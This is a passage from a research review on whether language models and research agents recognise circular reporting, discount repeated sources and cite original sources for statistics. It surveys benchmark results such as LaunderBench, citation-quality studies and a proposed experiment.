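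The table shows how many claims each model called established. The last column comes from a separate question about what the origin was and how many origins there were.

| Model | Established, one origin | Established, two origins | Single origin correctly identified and counted |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 4 | 93 | 100 |
| o3 | 12 | 71 | 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 0 | 50 | 88 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 53 | 62 | 69 |
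| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 68 | 75 | 17 |
| GPT-4.1 | 89 | 100 | 91 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 98 | 98 | 84 |
| GPT-4o | 100 | 100 | 59 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 100 | 100 | 35 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 99 | 99 | 0 |
| Qwen2.5-32B | 72 | 66 | 4 |
| Qwen3-30B | 76 | 69 | 1 |

Haiku and Sonnet had laundering rates of 0.02 and 0.00 in the main test, but in this test they accepted most of the claims with a shared origin. Jiao and colleagues then rewrote the registry entries as personal notes in which the writer called the figure a guess. No model accepted more than 4 of the 100 claims in either version. Haiku and Sonnet had evidently reacted to the wording of the origin in the main test, and only GPT-5.5, o3 and Opus responded strongly to the links themselves.

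Accepting a claim that rests on one registry entry is sometimes reasonable, since many people would take a town's founding date from a single official register. It is more telling that most models' answers changed little when a second, independent entry appeared. Even this may not be a fault in models that accepted nearly everything, because they may treat one neutral record as sufficient. Jiao and colleagues acknowledge that such a model might still consult the links.

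For someone tracing statistics, the links-only test is probably the better guide, because few writers admit that they made a number up.

Model size predicts the main results poorly. Haiku, from Anthropic's smallest tier, laundered 2% of the claims, while GPT-4o and GPT-4.1, which are larger than OpenAI's mini models of the same generations, laundered 72% and 62%. In an additional test, the low-cost gpt-5-mini laundered none and accepted every control. Size did seem to help within a generation, since GPT-4o laundered 24 fewer claims than GPT-4o-mini.

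Model size seems to matter more in the links-only test, where Opus changed its answers much more than Sonnet or Haiku. Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Jiao and colleagues tested separately, also responded strongly, accepting 18 claims with one origin and 99 with two. But GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 responded little or not at all, so size alone isn't enough. Training a model to reason may matter more, but prompting it to reason isn't a substitute. When GPT-4o-mini had to reason step by step before answering, its laundering rate fell only from 0.96 to 0.89.

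### Recognizing an origin and using it

Gemini 2.5 Flash correctly identified the single origin in 84 of the links-only cases but still accepted 98 of the claims, so a model can identify a claim's origin without using that information in its answer.

Jiao and colleagues studied this in two steps. A model reads the pages and writes a short summary, and the answer is then based on the summary alone. In a second version, the model also labels the claim as resting on independent primary sources, a single unverified origin or circular reporting. In a third, Claude Opus writes both the summary and the label. Each number in the table is out of 100 weak-origin scenarios.

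| Model | Correct labels | Laundered, own summary | Laundered, own summary and label | Laundered, Opus's summary and label |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 23 | 96 | 73 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1-mini | 55 | 76 | 44 | 0 |
| GPT-4o | 97 | 76 | 3 | 0 |
| GPT-4.1 | 92 | 78 | 8 | 0 |

GPT-4o labeled 97 of the 100 weak cases correctly, yet 76 of the answers written from its summaries called the claim established. Attaching its own label cut that to 3. GPT-4o also called 72 of these claims established when it had the pages themselves, so the handoff accounts for little of the problem, although Jiao and colleagues conclude that the correct judgment is lost there. The model seems to make the judgment when a prompt asks for it, but often doesn't make or use it otherwise.

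The label works because the answering model follows it. When Jiao and colleagues used labels from a less accurate model, the answers laundered 159 of the 164 claims with a wrong label and none of the 236 with a right one. A label written as an ordinary sentence worked as well as one in a structured field. With correct labels, all four models also accepted all 96 controls.

A model that assigns labels needs testing on good sources as well as bad ones. Mistral-7B, a small open model, labeled all 100 weak cases correctly but got only 1 of the 96 controls right, because it called almost everything weak. The labels also had no option for a claim that many pages repeat from one sound source, which is the usual situation when a news story cites a study. Jiao and colleagues have since added the number of independent sources to the record. An agent that passes a statistic to another model should probably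 also send the address of the original source.

GPT-5.5 did almost perfectly in LaunderBench, but it made a similar mistake with real medical papers. In *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough*, Krishna, Harit and colleagues (2026) used clinical trials with more than one publication. For example, one trial of the migraine drug erenumab led to a main report and a later analysis, while an independent trial tested the same drug. GPT-5.5 picked out the independent trial in all 10 attempts when asked directly, but when it weighed the evidence in a separate conversation, it counted the later analysis as independent support in all 5 attempts.

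The same thing happened for an asthma drug and a class of kidney treatments, so the evidence covers three medical topics. In two later topics, labeling the reports by trial and telling the model to group them cut the error from 4 of 5 attempts to none. A second paper from the same trial can contain new results, so it may be harder to recognize as dependent than a page that just repeats a number.

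In *What Counts as Evidence?*, Zhang, Jiang and Lu (2026) found that the effect also depends on the scenario. They gave models invented disputes in which two messengers carried either the same record or two separate ones. Switching between the two versions moved GPT-5.4's choices by 75 percentage points, GPT-6 Sol's by 42 and Claude Opus 4.7's by 27. In another set of disputes, which also varied the sources' past accuracy and the quality of the evidence, the switch moved GPT-6 Sol's choices by less than 1 point. A model's result in one kind of scenario may therefore be a poor guide to how it will treat repeated sources in another.

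Some newer models can discount dependent reports almost exactly when the prompt tells them how the reports are related. *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion* (Shao, Rezaei and Kamali, 2026) gave models reports that were each 65% likely to be right and calculated how much several reports from one source should count. Three identical copies should count as one report, but Claude Haiku 5.5 treated them as about 2.9. Three partly dependent reports should have counted as 1.70. Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol both gave them that weight, while Haiku gave them 2.64. Haiku ran with its thinking stage turned off and the other two could reason, so model size may not explain the gap.

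Telling a model to count each source only once isn't a safe fix. In Shao and colleagues' test, this instruction improved Haiku's estimates when the reports were copies. It worsened them when the reports came through the same source but had independent errors, and it also worsened those of Opus and GPT-6.1 Sol. Similarly, if two agencies calculate a statistic separately from the same census, comparing their results can still reveal arithmetic mistakes.

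### Repetition without visible links

On the web, copies often don't cite the page they came from. Several experiments show that repetition can still persuade a model.

Naphade (2026), in *Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?*, collected 1,635 controversial yes-or-no questions and web documents that supported each answer. For a sample of 200 questions, models received up to 10 documents that contradicted their initial answer, either different documents or paraphrases of a single one. The table shows how often each model changed its answer.

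| Model | Different documents | Paraphrases of one document |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-8B | 67.6% | 76.5% |
| Gemini 2.5 | 63.7% | 75.6% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 62.9% | 69.8% |
| Qwen3-32B | 67.3% | 73.7% |

All four models changed their answers more often after reading paraphrases of one document than after reading different documents, even though the paraphrases contained only that one document's evidence. For Llama, different documents worked better when there were only one or two texts, and paraphrases worked better as the number grew. The effect was weaker when the models started with one document on each side. Some of it could come from differences in the writing, since an OpenAI model wrote the paraphrases and the other documents were paragraphs from websites.

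Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026) found in *Whose Facts Win?* that models prefer some types of sources to others, but that repeating information from a less credible source can reverse this preference.

Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales (2026), in *Copies Are Not Confirmations*, tested how exact copies of a report affect whether models accept false claims about invented people. Llama 3.2, a small model, accepted 6% of the claims after one report and 71% after three identical reports from different outlets. For phi4, a larger model, the figures were 21% and 90%. With ten copies, acceptance fell to 44% for Llama and 50% for phi4. When three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims and phi4 accepted 62%, so the number of outlets mattered as well as the number of copies.

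Adding a note that all the reports were reprints of one wire story made little difference to how often Llama and phi4 accepted the claims, but it reduced Gemini 2.5 Pro's acceptance from 76% to zero. Gemini 2.5 Flash accepted 93% of the claims after a single report, so most of its acceptance did not depend on repetition.

### How far the results carry

Claude Opus, which wrote the LaunderBench scenarios, and GPT-5.5, which checked them, both scored 0.00. A model might recognize patterns in its own writing, or approve scenarios that suit it. Jiao and colleagues had o3 and Gemini 3.1 Pro write 30 more scenarios each. The five models with the lowest laundering rates laundered none of these, while the other five commercial models each laundered at least 5 of the 30 scenarios in each set.

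But the rates changed a great deal. GPT-4o-mini laundered 96% of Opus's scenarios, 37% of o3's and 47% of Gemini's. The test is therefore good evidence of which of these commercial models are prone to laundering, but not of how often they would do it elsewhere. Some cautious models also accepted fewer of Gemini's controls, although most of that drop disappeared with a more neutral prompt.

Other checks concerned the scenarios and the scoring:

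- Gemini 2.5 Pro rechecked the original set and passed 94 of the 100 weak scenarios. Dropping the scenarios it rejected changed no model's rates by more than 0.03.
- Four people reviewed 40 scenarios, and a majority approved 39 and correctly identified the origin in all 40. One of the four had designed the study, but the other three approved all 40 between them.
- The judge, GPT-4.1-mini, was also one of the tested models. Two stronger judges agreed with it on about 98% of decisions about whether an answer called the claim established. The majority view of five human annotators matched its decisions on all 72 answers they had in common.
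- Nineteen models tried to answer the questions without any pages. They produced only 11 apparent matches in 1,900 attempts, mostly common words. Opus reproduced three of its own invented values, so a model that writes a test may be able to guess some of its answers.

The prose is still synthetic, while real pages have reputations, histories and more ambiguous wording. As a partial check, Jiao and colleagues collected 20 documented cases of circular reporting, such as the false story about who invented the toaster. Given only pages that repeated them, GPT-4o-mini classified 12 of the 20 claims as established and Opus classified 1. This agrees with the main results, but Opus sometimes used prior knowledge that a claim was false, a problem invented claims avoid.

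In the main test, the models receive the pages instead of searching for them. Jiao and colleagues also ran GPT Researcher, an open-source research agent, with a simulated search engine. It never retrieved the weak origin in 120 runs, although the pages it found listed that origin as a reference. It laundered all 60 claims with GPT-4o-mini and 4 of 60 with Haiku. A model that relies on the origin's wording has less evidence when its searches miss that page.

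Every LaunderBench page also shows what it cites. *Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (Bara, 2026) shows that without those links, the same set of reports could come from copying or from independent evidence, so the reports alone aren't enough to tell which. Similar wording helps identify copying only when the copies are close. Metales and colleagues found that 18.9% of 200,000 news articles from 2017 to 2019 had a near-copy at another outlet. Their text-matching program caught 92% of lightly edited reprints, but none of the 200 articles that each of three language models had reworded.

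A team could turn this approach into a source-tracing test by placing invented pages in a frozen web and asking the agent for the address of the original page. It could then remove links or alter the number on some pages and measure how much each change lowers the score. It would also need to invent many related pages, including some that give similar figures with different definitions. Otherwise, a search for "Karneth bronze" would return only the five pages in the chain, making the origin much easier to find than that of a real statistic.

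## Whether agents cite original sources in ordinary research

Most people who use an agent ask it questions like how many people use ChatGPT or what cybercrime costs, and never ask it to trace a statistic to its source. The agent decides which pages to cite. A source-tracing score would be more useful if it predicted how well agents choose those pages, but no study seems to have measured both abilities in the same systems.

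How well an agent traces statistics when asked may not predict whether it cites original sources in ordinary research, where it has to work out for itself that the origin matters. In LaunderBench, Jiao and colleagues found that GPT-4o could usually recognize a weak origin when asked, but often didn't take it into account in its answers.

*Data Citation for Large Language Models* (2026) points out that research on AI citations deals almost entirely with letting readers verify claims, and rarely with where the claims came from. Some of this research still gives indirect evidence about whether agents cite original sources, because it records what they search for, open and cite.

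### What agents find and what they cite

In *Characterizing Web Search by Conversational LLM Agents*, Amani, Lee and colleagues (2026) analyzed 171,264 conversations donated by 613 users of ChatGPT, Claude, Grok and DeepSeek. They also sent 1,000 prompts from the ChatGPT conversations to a model from each company and let the model decide whether to search. Claude Sonnet 4.6 searched the web in response to 825 of the prompts, and GPT-5.3-chat in response to only 140. A tracing test would probably not show this difference, since both models would search if asked to find a web page.

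When the services searched in the donated conversations, the results depended heavily on the search engine. Reddit and YouTube dominated the results for ChatGPT and Grok but never appeared in Claude's. Most statistics on those two sites are presumably secondhand, so an agent may start with few original sources to choose from.

DeepSeek cited 34% of the returned pages, Claude 20%, ChatGPT 13% and Grok under 2%. The cited pages tended to come from more popular websites than the results as a whole. Amani and colleagues describe these sites as more authoritative, but the ranking they used, Tranco, measures popularity. A preference for popular sites could favor relays, because a newspaper usually has more readers than the journal or statistics office it reports on.

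Amani and colleagues also split the answers into individual claims and looked for pages that supported each one. For ChatGPT, Claude and Grok, between 14% and 53% of claims were supported only by pages that the search returned but the answer didn't cite. So an agent may find the original source and not cite it. The study can't show how often this happens, because it doesn't label which pages are original sources. Outsiders can't add the labels either, because the donated conversations are private.

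### Company websites and "primary" sources

Marketing researchers have measured how often agents cite a company's own website, which is a little closer to original sourcing. In *What Drives AI Citations?*, Chen and Koudas (2026) asked three services 651 questions about US home internet every day for 90 days. Internet providers' own sites received 64.3% of ChatGPT's citations, 16.8% of Gemini's and 6.8% of Perplexity's. All three services ran on small or basic models, and Perplexity cited nothing in 96% of its answers.

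*What Drives Citations in Production Large Language Models?* (2026), which covers two million citations, also found that companies controlled far more of the addresses cited by ChatGPT (39.3%) than of those cited by Gemini (13.8%). But when *Generative Engine Optimization* (2025) tested questions about well-known and niche brands, company sites made up only about 5–7% of ChatGPT's sources. The two studies used different questions and models, so they don't show that ChatGPT's citations changed over time.

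These percentages are a poor substitute for a count of original sources. A provider's site is the natural source for its own prices, but it can also repeat someone else's statistic. Chen and Koudas also counted dealers' websites as the providers' own.

*SourceBench* rates the quality of cited pages. Jin, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *SourceBench*, collected 3,996 sources from 12 systems: eight language models, Google and three AI search tools. The 100 questions covered shopping, factual research, fact-checking, debates and everyday queries. A language model scored each page from 1 to 5 on eight measures:

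- relevance, factual accuracy and objectivity
- freshness, and whether the author and the owner are accountable
- the site's reputation, and how clear the layout is.

GPT-5 came first with a weighted score of 89.1 out of 100. The other 11 systems scored between 78.3 and 83.4. GPT-5 also had the highest average for factual accuracy, at 4.77 out of 5.

Part of the accuracy score depends on "primary sources", which here means government, educational and scientific sources in general rather than the origin of a particular claim. A page earns a 5 if it *cites* such sources so, taken literally, a news story that cites a government report could get a 5. OpenAI's event page, which lists its 800 million users without citing anything, might get a 3, the score for plausible claims without evidence. The reputation score has a similar problem, because any page on a university site automatically gets a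 5, which would include Georgetown's summary of the propaganda study. GPT-5 evidently chose more reputable pages than the other systems, and more of them may have been originals, but SourceBench's scores don't show whether they were.

The scores are also less accurate than Jin and colleagues suggest. They compared the scoring model with two human graders on 45 pages and reported that its average error was within half a point on every measure, but their table lists an error of 0.91 for freshness and slightly more than half a point for relevance and ownership. The examples in the model's prompts came from the same 45 pages, so its errors on new pages could be larger.

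### Passing a support check with relays alone

Onweller, Lumer and colleagues (2026), in *Cited but Not Verified*, tested whether citations in research reports support the claims attached to them. They had 14 models write reports with web search, and a program matched each sentence to its citations. Each citation then had to pass three checks:

- **Link works:** the address returns a readable page.
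- **Relevant content:** the page is about the same topic as the claim.
- **Fact check:** the page supports the claim's facts, numbers and dates. The citation fails if they are missing or uncertain.

A program did the first check, and a judge model did the other two. The table shows the percentage of citations that passed for seven of the models.

| Model | Link works | Relevant content | Fact check |
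|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 98.7% | 95.7% | 76.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 98.9% | 91.1% | 68.9% |
| GPT-5.2 | 98.3% | 92.3% | 58.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 94.1% | 80.7% | 48.5% |
| GPT-5.4 | 100.0% | 93.7% | 47.7% |
| GPT-5 Mini | 99.3% | 87.4% | 38.9% |
| OSS-120B | 83.9% | 68.7% | 24.4% |

Almost every link worked, but for many models about half the citations failed the fact check. Some of those failures may be parsing errors. If several sentences come before a citation, the parser applies the citation to all of them, even if it belongs only to the last. The sample may also be smaller than the 130 questions Onweller and colleagues describe, because the share of questions for which each model produced a cited report fits a sample of 30 (83.3%, for example, is 25 out of 30).

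Citations were less likely to support their claims when agents searched more. As the limit on tool calls rose from 2 to 150, the share of citations that passed the fact check fell from 79% to 17% for GPT-5.4 and from 80% to 58% for Claude Opus 4.6. This is a concern for source tracing, which often takes many searches, but it may matter less there because a tracing answer has to get only one claim right.

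The three checks don't test whether a citation points to the original source of a claim. Suppose a report says that AI search tools gave wrong answers to more than 60% of queries, and cites The Decoder's *Study finds AI search engines struggle with news attribution*. The citation passes all three checks because the link works, the story is about AI search tools, and it gives that figure. But The Decoder is repeating a figure that it credits to the Tow Center for Digital Journalism at Columbia University, which published it in CJR's *AI Search Has a Citation Problem*.

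In February 2025, Tow Center researchers gave eight chatbots excerpts from news articles and asked for each article's headline, publisher, date and URL. They used only excerpts for which Google returned the original article in its first three results. Error rates ranged from 37% for Perplexity to 94% for Grok 3. Even when asked directly for the article, the chatbots didn't always cite the original. Perplexity Pro cited syndicated copies for 3 of 10 excerpts from the Texas Tribune. Because of its age, the test is weak evidence about current products.

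Nolan (2025), in *AI search engines are confidently wrong more than half the time*, covered the same study for Fortune, so citing both could make the report look better without adding evidence. The full headline says the tools are wrong that often "when they cite sources", which sounds like an error rate for ordinary answers.

A more thorough support check would have the same limitation. *DeepTRACE*, by Narayanan Venkit, Laban and colleagues, compares every statement in an answer with every source the answer lists. It reports that between 40% and 80% of citations were accurate, depending on the system. Its method would also count The Decoder as an accurate citation.

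### Citing pages without opening them

In *Quantifying Claim Smoothing by LLM Research Agents*, Singha Roy, Wadhwa and Durrett (2026) studied reports whose conclusions go further than their sources. They call a claim smoothed if it draws a conclusion from several pieces of evidence and at least some of them support it, but the claim as a whole is stronger or broader than the evidence justifies.

To measure this, they extract a report's main conclusions and have one model search the cited pages for support while another looks for limits and counterevidence. A judge model then scores each conclusion from 1 (no smoothing) to 5, where 3 or more means material smoothing. They tested seven systems on four sets of research questions. On the largest set, 27% of GPT-5.6 Sol's conclusions scored 3 or more, compared with 52% of Claude Opus 5.5's and 93% of Gemini Deep Research's.

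The scores involve a good deal of judgment. Two people who scored the same 73 claims gave identical scores 58% of the time, and the judge matched one of them 56% of the time. Of the claims that the judge scored 3 or more, that person scored only 62% that high.

The agents rarely opened the pages they cited. GPT-5.6 Luna opened 19% of them and Claude Sonnet 5 opened 2%. Luna mostly worked from search excerpts with a median length of 585 characters. If a news story names its source outside the excerpt, an agent that reads only the excerpt will miss the attribution.

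Singha Roy and colleagues then gave Luna and Sonnet the full text of the pages they had cited, instructions to match their claims to the evidence, or both. The table shows the percentage of conclusions that scored 3 or more.

| Setting | GPT-5.6 Luna | Claude Sonnet 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Original web search | 29% | 61% |
| Web search with instructions | 26% | 44% |
| Full pages | 23% | 51% |
| Full pages with instructions | 12% | 25% |

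Both changes together helped much more than either did alone. The same could be true of sourcing, though nobody has tested it. If so, telling an agent to cite original sources would do little unless it also opened the pages.

The smoothing score checks a report only against the pages it cites. If a relay has dropped a qualification and the report cites only that relay, the judge can't detect the omission. One academic paper, for example, repeats the figure of 100 million ChatGPT users without saying that it was an estimate. A report that cited only that paper could present the figure as certain and get a good score, while a report that made the same claim but also cited the original might be marked down for ignoring the qualification.

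### A study that would measure both

The design below is this report's own proposal, and nobody has run it. It gives the same models the same statistics under two prompts:

- **Explicit:** "Where was the figure of 800 million weekly ChatGPT users first published?"
- **Ordinary:** "Did ChatGPT have 800 million weekly users in October 2025?"

Both prompts contain the figure, so it is equally easy to search for in each. Neither includes a starting page, because the page's links would help the agent trace the claim. Each prompt runs in a fresh session with the same tools, effort setting and frozen web.

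The system prompt, the instructions a model receives before the user's question, also has to stay the same. The default system prompt in *LiveBrowseComp* (2026), a test of search agents, already includes the instruction to "prioritize primary sources", which could shrink the gap between the two prompts. System prompts also affect whether a model searches at all. When Amani and colleagues gave OpenAI's o4-mini the search instructions written for GPT-5.3-chat, it searched on 478 of the 1,000 prompts instead of 634.

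The score is the smallest number of steps from the cited page back to the original source. For the ChatGPT figure, OpenAI's event page scores 0 and Tech.eu's story scores 1. Ukrainska Pravda's story scores 2, because it credits TechCrunch. Answers that cite nothing, or cite a page without the figure, can't be scored this way and need their own categories. Since step counts can be ambiguous, the main result should be the share of answers that score 0.

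An ordinary answer may cite several sources for one figure, which gives it more chances to include the original. The main analysis should therefore use only the first citation, and a second analysis can use the one closest to the original. The team should also note whether the answer's text names the figure's producer, since "according to OpenAI" with a link to a news story is better sourcing than the link alone.

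Comparing the two totals would show how much worse a model does when nobody asks for the origin, but not whether a model that can trace a particular statistic is more likely to source it well. The table gives results for two invented models, each tested on 150 statistics.

| Result | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Traced to the original when asked | 90 of 150 | 90 of 150 |
| Cited the original in an ordinary answer | 45 of 150 | 45 of 150 |
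| Cited it, among statistics the model could trace | 40 of 90 (44%) | 27 of 90 (30%) |
| Cited it, among statistics the model couldn't trace | 5 of 60 (8%) | 18 of 60 (30%) |

The two models have the same totals, but only Model A's tracing results help predict which statistics it will cite to the original source. Model B cites the original 30% of the time whether or not it can trace the statistic.

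With 150 statistics, the study would have an 80% chance of detecting a gap of about 12 percentage points between the prompts, if they led to different results on 30% of the statistics. The number of models limits how well the study can test whether the best tracers are also the best at ordinary sourcing. With ten models, the rank correlation between the two scores would have to reach about 0.65 to be statistically significant.

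A third prompt could combine the ordinary question with an instruction to cite the original source of every figure. Adding it would take little work, because the benchmark would already include the statistics and their citation chains. If the instruction closed most of the gap, users could get better sourcing by adding one sentence to their questions.
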